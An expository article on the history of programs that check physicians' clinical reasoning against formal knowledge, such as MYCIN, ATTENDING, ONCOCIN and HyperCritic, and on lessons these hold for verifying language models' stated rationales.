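# Automated checking of physicians' reasoning and what it teaches about verifying AI rationales

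## What it means to check clinical reasoning by machine

A *checker* of clinical reasoning is a computer program that compares a physician's decision, or the reasons for it, with machine-readable medical knowledge and reports the differences. Physicians and computer scientists built the first checkers in the early 1980s, for anesthesia and cancer chemotherapy. Later checkers dealt with high blood pressure, gunshot wounds and diabetes. The same approach is now also used on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary prose. These models now give reasons for their medical answers, and those reasons need checking too.

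### Rules, inference and advice

Checkers grew out of expert systems, programs that make a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, facts and relations it reasons from, and an inference engine, which applies them to one patient's data. It then gives advice, either a diagnosis or a drug and a dose. In MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics, the knowledge base consisted of if-then rules. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that one of the simplest rules barred tetracycline, a common antibiotic, for any patient under seven.

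MYCIN combined its rules by working backwards from a goal, such as naming the organism behind a case of meningitis. It collected the rules that bore on the goal and turned their conditions into further goals. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, follows one such chain. It starts with a rule about bacterial meningitis in patients on corticosteroids, which assigns some evidence to three bacteria, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. To apply it, the program must establish whether the patient takes steroids. A second rule states that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids, and a third that a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defenses) is not immunosuppressed. The physician can say whether the patient is a compromised host, so the program prompts for that answer. If it is no, the program infers that the patient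 has not received steroids, and the first rule does not apply. The program uses the age rule later, when it has its list of likely organisms and must choose a drug.

MYCIN's age rule for tetracycline does not include the reason for it. Tetracycline binds to calcium in developing teeth and permanently discolors them, but MYCIN contained no statement about teeth. When a physician typed "why" during a consultation, the program replied with another rule, the one that required the information it had asked for. Clancey noticed this gap when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He concluded that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. A program that holds only the rule cannot tell a sensible exception from a mistake.

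### From giving advice to commenting on a plan

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few, if any, of these programs had an active role as consultants to physicians, after decades of promises. Part of the reason was that the programs were unreliable. Their rules interacted in unforeseen ways, and the problem grew worse as a program covered a larger field. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, a proposal for a system to assist trauma surgeons, notes that physicians also tended to reject tools they found intrusive or slow, or that seemed to challenge their judgment. In much of medicine there is seldom one correct plan, since training, experience and equipment differ from one hospital to the next, so a program that prints one good plan only contradicts a physician who has a different good plan.

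Some developers therefore reversed the order of work by building *critiquing systems*, in which the physician first enters a plan and the program then comments on it. A *comment* is one remark about one action or omission, such as "the dose is too high" or "no one has measured the potassium".

ATTENDING was the first program to be called a critiquing system. Perry Miller, an anesthesiologist at Yale, presented it in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). The physician described the patient and proposed a way to give the anesthetic. ATTENDING stored the possible choices in a network that ran from general decisions to specific ones, and it linked parts of that network to records of how medical problems affect anesthesia. As Gertner describes it, the program assessed the risks of the proposed technique, looked for alternatives, and wrote a critique in English that also confirmed acceptable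 choices.

The method in Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) centers on identifying and discussing risks and the trade-offs among them. For example, if a patient has asthma and a full stomach, quickly placing a breathing tube protects the lungs from vomited food but can also set off an asthma attack. Either choice carries a danger, so a verdict of "right" or "wrong" would be of little use, while a discussion of both dangers might help. Miller also expected this approach to have social and medicolegal advantages over programs that in effect tell a physician how to practice. The paper reports experimental use in teaching anesthesia residents, which shows that the program could run and that people found a use for it, but not whether its comments improved anyone's care.

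Miller then tried the approach in fields chosen for their differences. HT-ATTENDING commented on the treatment of high blood pressure, where many drugs were available and knowledge was changing fast. VQ-ATTENDING dealt with mechanical ventilation, which had no standard procedure, so it derived treatment goals from the patient's condition and judged how well the physician's settings served them. ICON took a radiologist's chest X-ray findings and a proposed diagnosis, and discussed how the findings bore on the diagnosis. These programs led to a general kit for building critiquing systems, which was intended to make them easier to build in other fields, according to the grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding.

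PHEO-ATTENDING, another system in the family, covered the tests for a suspected pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor of the adrenal gland. The tests are costly, and specialists disagree about which to order and when. If a checker's knowledge base records the habits of one specialist, it will fault every physician who learned from another, and a disagreement among experts will look like the physician's error. Critiquing can reduce this problem because, as Gertner points out, a critiquing system can allow for a range of acceptable solutions, but somebody still has to decide which opinions fall within that range.

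Schwartz and colleagues thought commenting on a plan was far easier than making one, which looks too optimistic for medicine. The claim holds best where a critic only has to enforce constraints, as in the kitchen-design programs of the period, which could flag a breach of a safety standard without working out where the stove should go. Gertner argues that a medical critic needs to know the best plan as closely as possible to tell a significantly worse plan from a harmless variation, and should therefore work out its own solution before comparing. The difficulty also depends on the field. Miller observed that some decisions stand alone (the choice of a drug to start anesthesia doesn't affect how the tube is inserted), while the right treatment for a stab wound may depend on the patient's other wounds, in which case the critic must judge the plan as a whole.

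Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, holds that anyone who critiques a treatment must work out what the treating physician intended. Programs that only give advice do not have to do this. Human critics also misjudge the physician's intention. When an internist reviewed a general practitioner's records on patients with high blood pressure, the practitioner's most common reason for dismissing a comment was that the internist had misunderstood the intention or reasoning behind the treatment.

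### The action, the reason, the fact and the patient

Suppose a physician withholds tetracycline from a six-year-old girl and notes that the drug would stain her teeth. A checker might test any of four things:

- the action, which is to withhold the drug;
- the reason given for it, which is to spare her teeth;
- the medical fact behind the reason, which is that tetracycline stains teeth while they are forming;
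- whether the fact applies to this patient, whose adult teeth are in fact still forming.

These can fail separately, though in a routine case they all hold. A physician who withholds tetracycline from the girl because he thinks it causes deafness follows MYCIN's rule, but his reason is false. Hearing loss is a known harm of gentamicin, a different antibiotic. If he withholds tetracycline from a forty-year-old man to protect his teeth, he relies on a true fact that doesn't apply to the patient. If the girl may have Rocky Mountain spotted fever, which can kill within days, the fact is true and applies to her, but it is too weak a reason to withhold the drug, because doxycycline, a tetracycline-family drug, is the standard treatment at any age.

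The physician's note is a *rationale*, the reasons given for a decision. "No tetracycline, because she is six and it would stain her teeth" is a complete rationale. A *causal claim* is a statement in a rationale that one thing caused or will cause another, such as the statement that the drug will stain her teeth. Most medical rationales contain at least one causal claim, since treatment aims to cause some outcomes and prevent others.

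The early programs tested actions. A physician gave ATTENDING a plan without reasons, so it had no rationale to examine. VQ-ATTENDING came closer because it used treatment goals, but it derived those goals itself from the patient's state, and Gertner notes that it could not criticize the choice of goals. In ICON, the findings serve as grounds for the diagnosis, so it is perhaps the closest of these programs to a check on reasons. These programs could test whether a fact applied to the patient only to the extent that a builder had written the right condition into the knowledge base. One such condition is "under seven", which stands in for "teeth still forming". A program that has only the age condition cannot detect when a patient meets one but not the other.

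The medical fact was usually missing from the program. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program applied a reduction factor of 0.75. It could display this step on request but could not give the reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes parts of the heart more likely to fire out of turn. The programmer had not put that knowledge into the program. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows who ran the program asked for this kind of justification. Swartout's solution was to store the causal facts and the principles of treatment separately, have another program write the dosing program from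 them, and record each step, so that every instruction could be traced to the fact that justified it.

Other researchers built diagnostic programs, described by Schwartz and colleagues, that linked diseases and findings by cause and effect and could test whether a cause was large enough for its supposed effect. If a patient had lost some blood, but too little to explain the anemia, the program would look for another source of bleeding or consider a laboratory error. This is a rather good check on whether a true causal fact explains this patient's illness. But exploring every case in full detail was too slow to be practical on the computers of the day, and someone had to write down the physiology first. By the mid-1980s, programs could in principle test all four things, but those that commented on physicians' plans mostly tested the action alone.

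### Typical patients and unforeseen ones

A checker's knowledge usually comes from experts, guidelines and protocols. A *guideline* is a set of published recommendations for typical patients with a condition. For example, a heart guideline may recommend a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, after a heart attack. A *protocol* is a detailed treatment schedule, stricter than a guideline and often taken from a clinical trial. A protocol for Hodgkin's disease may fix each drug, its dose, the day of each cycle on which it is given, and the white-cell count below which treatment must wait.

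A *justified deviation* is a departure from a guideline that informed reviewers judge right for the patient, as when a physician omits a recommended beta blocker because the patient has severe asthma, which the drug could worsen. A checker that only compares actions with the guideline cannot distinguish this from forgetting the drug.

*Brittleness* is sudden failure on a case that the builders of a knowledge base did not foresee. MYCIN's rules covered blood infections and meningitis, but if a user entered a patient with pneumonia as though the infection were in the blood, the program would still produce a recommendation, although it first printed a warning about its scope. Van der Lei, in a chapter written with Mark Musen, stresses that the output may give no sign that a case lies outside the knowledge base. The same chapter retells a story about ONCOCIN, a program for cancer chemotherapy,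 which recommended a full dose for a young woman with Hodgkin's disease. Her physician ignored the advice because she was to be a bridesmaid the next day and did not want to be nauseated at the wedding. Reviewers might well consider that deviation justified. No one had thought to include weddings in the knowledge base, and even if someone had, another patient could have had a different reason, such as an examination or a long flight.

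Musen and van der Lei argue that programs that learn from data can be brittle, as well as those that use hand-written rules. A statistical program for diagnosing abdominal pain will fail in a region where schistosomiasis, a parasitic infection, is common, if its builder didn't think to include that disease. This program too may return a wrong answer with no sign that the case is unusual. Their argument concerns classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, so it does not transfer directly to language models, which have no such list.

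### Whether the stated reason is the real one

These checks assume that the stated rationale is the real one. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. A physician who orders a brain scan for fear of a lawsuit but writes "to exclude bleeding" in the chart has given a medically sound rationale that is not faithful. Comparing the note with a guideline would not reveal this, because every statement in the note may be true.

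Musen and van der Lei collect evidence that experts, even honest ones, often cannot report how they decide. In one experiment, stockbrokers rated how much different features of an investment influenced them, and their ratings poorly matched the weights that a statistical analysis recovered from their actual decisions. In another, plant pathologists supplied rules for classifying soybean diseases, and these did worse than rules a computer derived from cases the pathologists had already diagnosed. Because builders filled knowledge bases largely by interviewing experts, the rules a checker uses to judge a rationale may themselves misdescribe how experts decide. Such rules may still be correct, but they need testing against cases, however confident the expert was.

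A program and a physician could name the same bacterium through different reasoning, so agreement on the answer is little evidence that they reasoned alike. MYCIN used much the same data as a physician, but Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* (1981) describes MYCIN's search as exhaustive and quite unlike the way people reason.

Some of these difficulties are different with a language model. ATTENDING had no reasons to examine, whereas a language model can generate as many as anyone asks for, including causal claims, so a checker has something to examine. But because a model can so easily write a plausible reason, there is cause to doubt that the reason produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the model's input or its written reasoning and running it again, which nobody can do with a physician. People must still write the knowledge base that the reasons are checked against,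 keep it current and fit it to unusual patients. The question is which limits of checking physicians against formal knowledge also apply to checking a language model's explanation.

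## ONCOCIN: comparing physicians' chemotherapy with formal protocols

Cancer chemotherapy looked like an easy field in which to compare physicians with formal knowledge, because much of the knowledge was already written down in the protocols for cancer trials. The Stanford group behind MYCIN had found it hard to get busy specialists to spell out what they knew. In mid-1979 the group began work on a program for these protocols, called ONCOCIN after oncology and MYCIN. Physicians in Stanford's oncology clinic started using it with lymphoma patients in May 1981.

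*ONCOCIN* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1981) describes the problem the program was meant to solve. A protocol often ran to 40 or 60 pages, and a major cancer center might use 30 to 60 protocols at once. No physician could remember all of this, yet many in busy clinics relied on memory. As a result, some patients suffered avoidable side effects and others got too little treatment. Each protocol was also an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments, and if physicians varied the treatments from patient to patient, the comparison between them became unreliable.

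The protocols were experiments, which researchers ran because nobody yet knew the best treatment for most cancers. A physician's departure from a protocol is therefore hard to interpret, because the treatment being tested may not have been the best one. A reduced dose, for example, could be right for the patient but bad for the trial.

### How the program reached a dose

ONCOCIN's knowledge base grew to more than 400 rules. It also held frames (records with named slots) for things such as diseases, protocols, drug combinations and measurements like the white-cell count. Lists of steps called control blocks set the order of work and were kept separate from the medical rules. The control block for giving advice had four steps: formulate a treatment, choose the tests, add any suggestions about the patient, and set the time until the next visit. Another block for the dose of a single drug determined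 how far to reduce the dose, then the units, the maximum allowed, the route and the number of days, and finally computed the amount from the patient's body surface area.

The program applied its medical rules when a step needed a value. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, 1984) prints two of the rules for the first of these dose steps. Rule 75 covers the first cycle after one that the physician had to abandon. If the blood counts are good enough for a full dose, the program still gives only 75 percent of the previous dose. Rule 78 covers low blood counts. The program works out one reduction for the white cell count and one for the platelet count, and applies the minimum of the two to the previous dose.

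Suppose a woman with Hodgkin's disease is taking MOPP, a combination of four drugs. One of them is procarbazine, usually given at 100 milligrams a day per square meter of body surface. She has 1.8 square meters, so her full dose is 180 milligrams. Her white cell count is somewhat low, which would reduce the dose to 75 percent, and her platelet count is further below normal, which would reduce it to 50 percent. The program uses the smaller percentage, so she gets 90 milligrams. If her counts were too low for any treatment that day, treatment would be delayed, and the last step of the advice block would set the length of the delay.

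ONCOCIN first tried rules that gave a value by definition, then ordinary rules. It used default rules, such as Rule 78, only when the others had failed to produce a value. Unlike MYCIN, which mostly worked backwards from a goal, ONCOCIN also worked forwards from new data. As soon as a physician entered a white-cell count, for example, every relevant rule that used the count could run. This suited the clinic because physicians already recorded each visit on a paper flowsheet. The screen imitated that form, so they could type what they would have written down anyway instead of answering a long series of prompts.

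Physicians could also add their own items to the flowsheet, as they did on paper, but the program did not use these entries when it worked out a treatment. For example, if the physician whose patient was about to be a bridesmaid had typed in the wedding, the recommended dose would have stayed the same.

The protocols also had gaps. If the lymphoma had spread further, one rule's only instruction was to refer the patient to the lymphoma clinic. If vincristine, one of the MOPP drugs, had caused significant toxicity, another rule's instruction was to "consider substituting velban", a related drug. It's hard to see how a checker could enforce the second rule, since a physician who considers velban and decides against it has followed the rule as fully as one who prescribes it. Shortliffe and colleagues stress that all protocols have important loopholes of this kind and typically leave unusual patients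 to the attending physician. The first version of ONCOCIN encoded only the protocols, without the expert judgment that fills the gaps.

### How experts rated the two treatments

*The Treatment Advice of a Computer-Based Cancer Chemotherapy Protocol Advisor* (David Hickam and colleagues, 1985) compared ONCOCIN's recommendations with the treatments physicians gave. Experts rated the quality of both, and the ratings were similar.

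ONCOCIN was built to follow the protocol, but a difference between its treatment and the physician's did not by itself show which was wrong. If the program had commented on every difference and the physician had always followed its advice, the quality of treatment would have stayed about the same on average.

Similar averages can arise in different ways, though. The experts may have found both treatments acceptable in nearly every visit where the two differed, in which case most comments would have wasted the physician's time. Or the program may have been clearly better in some visits and clearly worse in others, so that the differences cancelled out. The comments would then have been valuable to a physician who could tell the good ones from the bad. An average also doesn't show whether a mistaken treatment was too aggressive or too cautious. Too high a dose risks a dangerous infection while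 the white cell count is low, and a needless delay gives the tumor time to grow, yet an expert might rate both equally low.

Agreement with the program would not have shown that a treatment was right, either, because agreement may have occurred mostly at the easy visits. When a patient's blood counts are normal and nothing unusual has happened, the protocol calls for the full dose, the physician gives it, and the experts approve. When the patient is doing poorly, everyone, including the experts, has more room to disagree.

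The program and the physicians also worked from the same protocols, so a mistake in a protocol could lead both to the same bad dose. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

These results also qualify Gertner's view, which draws on Miller's work, that oncology protocols are among the most straightforward fields for critiquing because the program only has to recognize where the physician's plan deviates from an established procedure. A program can find deviations this way, but a written protocol does not settle whether a deviation is a mistake. The same problem arises if someone grades a language model's answer by its distance from a guideline.

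### Overriding the advice

The original version of ONCOCIN displayed its recommended treatment, and the physician could view an explanation before approving or changing it. The program stored any changes for later review. Physicians also had to justify every change, and Gertner reports that they had significant difficulty doing so.

The ratings help explain the complaint. Physicians in a busy clinic had to defend every change to the program's treatments, which were on average only about as good as their own. They would probably tolerate being asked for reasons once a month if the request usually pointed to a slip, but would soon give perfunctory answers if requests came often and were frequently misplaced.

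But dropping the justifications meant losing physicians' typed reasons for overrides. These were rationales, which ATTENDING and the other early programs never received. With enough of them, the Stanford group could have learned which departures from a protocol physicians considered reasonable, and why. Perhaps a short list of common reasons would have been a tolerable compromise, though it would have missed reasons nobody had thought of, such as a wedding.

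In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe turned the program into a critiquing system instead. ONCOCIN still worked out its own treatment from the patient's data, but it withheld the result and prompted the physician for a plan. It then listed the significant differences between the two and offered to explain them. The physician could ignore the offer and continue without having to justify anything.

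The program gave its explanations one rule at a time. For example, the physician of the woman whose procarbazine the program had cut to 90 milligrams might have ordered 150. The program would list the difference. If the physician wanted to know more, it would display Rule 78 in English and add the facts behind the rule, including the reductions for low white cells and low platelets, to a list that Gertner calls the agenda. The physician might pick the platelets, see the count the program had used, and notice that it was last week's. The physician would then have found in two steps that the program's dose was wrong.

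Gertner thinks it is somewhat awkward and slow for the physician to have to draw out a critique piece by piece. This may work for a consultation before treatment, but hardly for a patient who is bleeding. The explanation is also limited to how ONCOCIN arrived at 90 milligrams. It gives no argument that 150 is too much for this woman, or that the physician chose it for a bad reason, since the program had no access to that reason. Later systems attempted to infer physicians' goals from their orders.

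### Comparing two plans from the top down

Because the decisions in a treatment plan depend on one another, a program that compares two plans line by line will produce some absurd comments. Langlotz and Shortliffe used hierarchical plan analysis to deal with this. The program arranges the physician's plan as a tree, with broad decisions at the top and details beneath them, and compares it with its own plan from the top down.

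Suppose the same woman comes back with good blood counts. ONCOCIN's plan is MOPP at full dose, which includes 2 milligrams of vincristine (the usual maximum) and 180 milligrams a day of procarbazine. Vincristine can damage the nerves, and her fingers have gone numb. Her physician thinks the numbness is serious enough to replace vincristine with 10 milligrams of velban, and also orders only 100 milligrams of procarbazine.

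A line-by-line comparison would find 2 milligrams in one plan and 10 in the other, and might report a fivefold overdose. Ten milligrams of vincristine could kill her, but she is getting velban, and 10 milligrams of velban is an ordinary dose for a woman of her size. The dose comment would distract the physician from the only question worth discussing, which is whether to change the drug.

The top-down comparison goes like this:

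1. At the top, the program compares the broad decision. Both plans give chemotherapy today, so it moves down a level.
2. It compares the drugs. Its own plan has vincristine where the physician's has velban, so it records that difference and goes no further down that branch. The doses of the two drugs are never compared.
3. Procarbazine is in both plans, so here it does go on to the dose. It finds 180 milligrams against 100 and records a second difference.
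4. It presents the two differences, and the physician can ask about either.

If the physician had decided to wait a week, the comparison would have ended at the first step, with one comment about the delay and none about doses.

The program also has to decide which differences are significant. Procarbazine comes in 50-milligram capsules, so a physician given a recommendation of 90 milligrams will order 100, and the program doesn't need to comment on the difference. Setting the limit is a medical judgment, and the limit may well differ from drug to drug, since an extra milligram matters far more with vincristine than with procarbazine.

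A program that stops at the highest difference can miss errors below it. Suppose the physician had mistakenly ordered 20 milligrams of velban. If the program drops the branch as soon as the drugs differ, it will miss a real overdose. To catch it, the program would have to provisionally accept the physician's choice of drug, work out the right dose of velban for this patient, and compare again. This makes a better critique because it separates an objection to the drug from an objection to the dose, but the program would need good knowledge of treatments it would not have recommended.

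### Why good advice was not enough for a good critique

By 1985 the Stanford group was redesigning ONCOCIN, and one lesson from the critiquing work was that knowledge good enough for giving advice was not organized well enough for critiquing. This seems odd at first, because experts rated the program's treatments as highly as physicians', so the same rules might be expected to work for commenting on a physician's treatment.

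Part of the answer is that an adviser needs only one way to reach one acceptable answer. If the final dose is right, it doesn't matter much whether the knowledge behind it is in a rule, in the order of the rules, or in a control block. Rule 78, for example, applies only after the program has tried all other methods, so its effect depends on which other rules exist and have failed. That works well for computing a dose, but a physician who reads the rule as an explanation can't tell what the other methods were or why none applied to this patient.

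The dependence of one decision on another was also partly implicit in ONCOCIN's procedure. When giving advice, the program chose a regimen and then calculated the dose of each drug in it, so it never had to handle a dose of the wrong drug. A physician's plan arrives all at once and may differ from the program's at any level, so the program needs an explicit record that the dose belongs to the drug and the drug to the regimen. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore had to add a hierarchical analyzer, which ONCOCIN had not needed for giving treatment advice.

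ONCOCIN was better suited to critiquing than MYCIN would have been. Its builders had separated the order of work from the medical rules, a distinction that Shortliffe and colleagues say was often unclear in programs built on MYCIN's framework. ONCOCIN could also translate both its rules and its control blocks into English, so the critiquing version could explain itself with little extra work.

ONCOCIN lacked the information needed to determine whether a physician's plan was worse than its own or merely different. It needed information about how much a plan could acceptably differ from its answer and what would go wrong beyond that limit. Its rules usually ended in a single value rather than a range. They also had no weights for uncertainty, so a comment based on an exact figure in the protocol appeared as authoritative as one based on a default rule. Rule 75, like MYCIN's age rule for tetracycline,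 came without its reason, so the program could not determine whether 85 percent of the previous dose would be reckless or sensible.

Velban tends to damage the nerves less than vincristine does, but it suppresses the bone marrow more. For the woman with numb fingers and good blood counts, that makes the change of drug reasonable. If her platelets were already low, the same change would be much more doubtful, and a useful comment would have to explain the trade-off between harm to her nerves and harm to her marrow. That explanation requires causal knowledge about what each drug does and a judgment about which harm matters more for her, and a rule that ends in "consider substituting velban" contains neither.

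The redesign mainly changed how the program's knowledge was organized. *Episodic skeletal-plan refinement based on temporal data*, a later paper on the program, describes a knowledge base designed to reflect a hierarchical model of the field, so the program now stored its knowledge in the levels that the critiquing version had needed. ONCOCIN filled in the details of an outline plan step by step, based on the patient's history and how long events had lasted. Either the physician or the program could take the lead. The group also built OPAL, an editor for entering new protocols.

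In the mid-1980s, however, when ONCOCIN was in routine experimental use, it still handled patients who responded to treatment in unexpected ways poorly. The Stanford researchers began separate work on how physicians revise a plan for such patients. Physicians have the most reason to depart from the written treatment in these cases, so this is where the program's comments most need to be right.

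## HyperCritic: reviewing hypertension treatment from computer records

Van der Lei and colleagues in the Netherlands built HyperCritic around 1990 to comment on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure, for which there was no protocol that most physicians accepted. Unlike ONCOCIN, HyperCritic did not compare a physician's plan with a written protocol or require the physician to type in the plan before it could comment. Its only input was the patient's record in ELIAS, a commercial system that more than 200 Dutch practices used, typically in place of paper charts. Physicians typed in each visit as usual, and HyperCritic could review their decisions without asking them anything.

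### Reconstructing decisions from prescriptions

A medical record lists prescriptions and measurements, so HyperCritic first had to infer what the physician had decided. It compared the prescriptions from one visit with those from earlier visits and classified each drug as started, stopped, increased, decreased or continued. It then combined these into larger actions. For example, if a physician stopped metoprolol and started pindolol on the same day, it inferred that one beta blocker had replaced the other. It also graded laboratory results against each laboratory's own normal range and inferred some findings from the treatment, marking muscle or joint pain as "likely" if the physician had prescribed ibuprofen, a painkiller.

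The program then tested each action for four kinds of problem:

- a contraindication or another reason against the choice, such as too high a dose or two drugs that patients should not take together;
- missing preparation, such as no kidney test before the first dose of a drug that can harm the kidneys;
- missing monitoring, such as no potassium measurement for a patient on a diuretic that lowers potassium;
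- an adverse effect, meaning a finding in the record that one of the patient's drugs can cause.

The tests were general procedures, and the medical facts they used were stored separately. The test for adverse effects, for example, looked up every known side effect of every blood-pressure drug the patient was taking, searched the record for each, and produced a comment when it found one. This separation made the facts easier to update but exceptions harder to add. In CARE, an earlier American program that reminded physicians of things they might have overlooked, a programmer could attach a condition to any rule to suppress it in a rare situation. HyperCritic had no place for such a condition, and it reported every possible side effect it found.

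HyperCritic stored causal facts, which most of ONCOCIN's rules lacked. For each side effect of a drug, it recorded how often the effect occurs, how serious it is and how strong the evidence is that the drug causes it. The program commented if a drug could cause a finding that the patient had, but it did not estimate whether the drug or something else had caused the finding in that patient.

### A patient on captopril

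Van der Lei prints part of one patient's record with comments from eight physicians and the program. In May 1987 the patient's blood pressure was 135/100, and the physician prescribed 25 milligrams of captopril three times a day. Captopril is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes the blood vessels by blocking production of a hormone that narrows them. On August 20 the pressure was 160/100. The physician doubled the captopril and added Moduretic, a tablet containing two diuretics, which make the kidneys excrete more salt and water. One, hydrochlorothiazide, lowers the potassium in the blood, and the other, amiloride, limits this effect.

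By the next visit, five months later, the pressure had fallen to 135/85. In May 1988 the patient came in with a rash on the forearms. A blood test in June showed raised creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work less well. The physician continued the treatment.

These are ten of the comments on the record:

| Visit | Comment | Raised by | Physicians who agreed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
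| August 20, 1987 | Do not combine a potassium-sparing diuretic with an ACE inhibitor | Panel | 5 |
| August 20, 1987 | Measure the potassium because of the diuretic | Panel | 7 |
| August 20, 1987 | The increase in captopril is too large | Panel | 2 |
| August 20, 1987 | The starting dose of hydrochlorothiazide is too high | HyperCritic alone | 6 |
| January 20, 1988 | The interval since the last visit is too long | HyperCritic alone | 8 |
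| April 8, 1988 | The pressure has responded well, so reduce the doses | Panel | 8 |
| May 26, 1988 | Captopril may be causing the rash, so stop it | Panel | 4 |
| May 26, 1988 | Measure the blood pressure | HyperCritic alone | 5 |
| June 3, 1988 | Creatinine has risen, and captopril can reduce kidney function | HyperCritic alone | 5 |
| June 3, 1988 | Reduced kidney function is a reason against the potassium-sparing diuretic | HyperCritic alone | 5 |

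HyperCritic also made the same comments as panel members about the drug combination, the potassium and the size of the increase. Captopril and amiloride both tend to raise potassium, and too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. Yet three of the eight physicians did not endorse the warning about combining them. Only two thought the captopril increase was too large, so most of the panel would have dismissed that comment.

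None of the physicians had objected to the five-month gap between visits, but all eight agreed with the comment when they saw it. After a change of drugs, the physician should measure the effect within six weeks. A human reviewer probably concentrates on what happened at each visit and can easily overlook one that never took place, but a program that calculates every interval will detect the gap.

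The comment on creatinine is a causal claim. Captopril can reduce kidney function, and the patient's creatinine was raised. But diuretics, which can leave a patient short of fluid, and high blood pressure itself can also raise creatinine. The comment is therefore a fair reason to check the patient's kidneys, but rather weak evidence against captopril.

Unusually, the physician had written down some causal reasoning. In May, the physician attributed the rash to sensitivity to sunlight, possibly caused by the captopril. A week later, the physician thought this less probable, because the rash had spared some sun-exposed skin and the patient had already taken captopril for a long time. Both are sensible arguments against the drug as the cause. HyperCritic could not have weighed them, because the physician had typed them as ordinary sentences and the program had no procedure for considering evidence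 against a suspected side effect.

### The test against eight physicians

In *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension*, Van der Lei, Musen and colleagues (1991) compared HyperCritic with the panel on 20 records covering 243 visits. They drew the records at random from 183 suitable patients in the two group practices that had used ELIAS longest. They excluded pregnant women and patients evaluated for hypertension at a hospital. The panel consisted of two senior hospital internists and six general practitioners, three from university institutes and three with no academic post.

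Working alone, each physician first commented on the records. The researchers pooled the comments, and each physician then judged every comment in the pool. HyperCritic reviewed the same records, and three outside referees checked which of its comments matched the panel's. HyperCritic had made 31 comments that no physician had made. The researchers submitted these to the panel as "additional comments", without mentioning a computer.

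The pool finally held 468 comments:

| Physicians who judged the comment correct | All comments | Comments HyperCritic made |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 260 | 118 |
| 4 or 5 | 115 | 41 |
| 3 or fewer | 93 | 10 |
| Total | 468 | 169 |

HyperCritic therefore made 118 of the 260 comments that at least six physicians accepted, and missed the other 142. It did much worse on diagnosis, where it missed 93 of 139 accepted comments (two thirds), than on choosing a treatment or carrying it out, where it missed 49 of 121 (about 40 percent).

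The 93 missed comments on diagnosis had four causes:

| Cause | Missed comments |
|---|---|
| The comment lay outside the field that the builders had set for the program | 80 |
| The program held the comment back because of a threshold | 6 |
| The comment depended on free text, which the program could not interpret | 5 |
| The program lacked the medical knowledge | 2 |

Most of these misses thus resulted from a decision by the builders. For example, they had ruled out any comment that a test was unnecessary. To make such a comment safely, a program would have to account for every reason the physician might have had for ordering the test, and HyperCritic dealt only with hypertension. The six comments that a threshold suppressed were about the minimum set of tests for a new patient.

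ELIAS had no codes for treatment without drugs, such as a diet, so HyperCritic could not comment on such treatment or on a physician's decision to move a patient from a diet to drugs. HyperCritic's builders had also forgotten to include what a physician should monitor after a patient stops taking blood-pressure drugs.

### What the scores measure

To compare the program with individual physicians, the researchers removed the comments that lay outside its field and those that depended on free text, which left 298 of the 468. They then treated HyperCritic and the eight physicians as nine reviewers who had each voted on every comment, and took the majority vote as correct. If HyperCritic had not made a comment, they counted that as a vote against the comment.

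*Sensitivity* is the share of the correct comments that a reviewer approved, and *specificity* is the share of the incorrect ones that the reviewer rejected. HyperCritic's sensitivity was 0.74 and its specificity 0.88. The Index of Merit is the sum of the two minus one:

0.74 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.62

The physicians' indexes ranged from 0.30 to 0.56. Someone who approved every comment would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and so an index of 0. One internist came fairly close to this, with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.36, and had the lowest index.

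Van der Lei and colleagues conclude that HyperCritic performed better than the physicians in its limited domain. But the index covers only the kinds of comments that HyperCritic could make, and the program made fewer than half of all the accepted comments. A practice that relied on it alone would have missed most of the useful remarks about diagnosis.

HyperCritic's own vote counted toward the majority, so each of its comments needed the support of only four of the eight physicians to reach five votes out of nine. By this standard, 159 of its 169 comments were correct, or 94 percent, the figure given in the thesis. If a comment needs the support of six physicians, only 118 were correct, or 70 percent. The physicians' own votes counted in the same way, so the comparison between the nine reviewers isn't obviously unfair, but the 94 percent figure overstates how widely physicians agreed with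 the program.

In another respect, the method put HyperCritic at a disadvantage. The physicians voted on a list of comments they were given, while the program got credit only for comments it had produced unprompted. Approving a good comment is easier than thinking of it, as the eight votes for the remark about the five-month gap show. If the researchers had counted only what each physician wrote in the first round, the physicians' sensitivity would probably have been lower.

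The more serious difficulty is that the reviewers agreed so little. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.20 for all nine reviewers, including HyperCritic. HyperCritic agreed with the others more than any other reviewer did, with a kappa of 0.25. The three reviewers who agreed best were an internist, a general practitioner and HyperCritic, with a kappa of 0.45. Perhaps the builders had mostly included advice that few physicians would dispute, while each physician also judged by personal habits.

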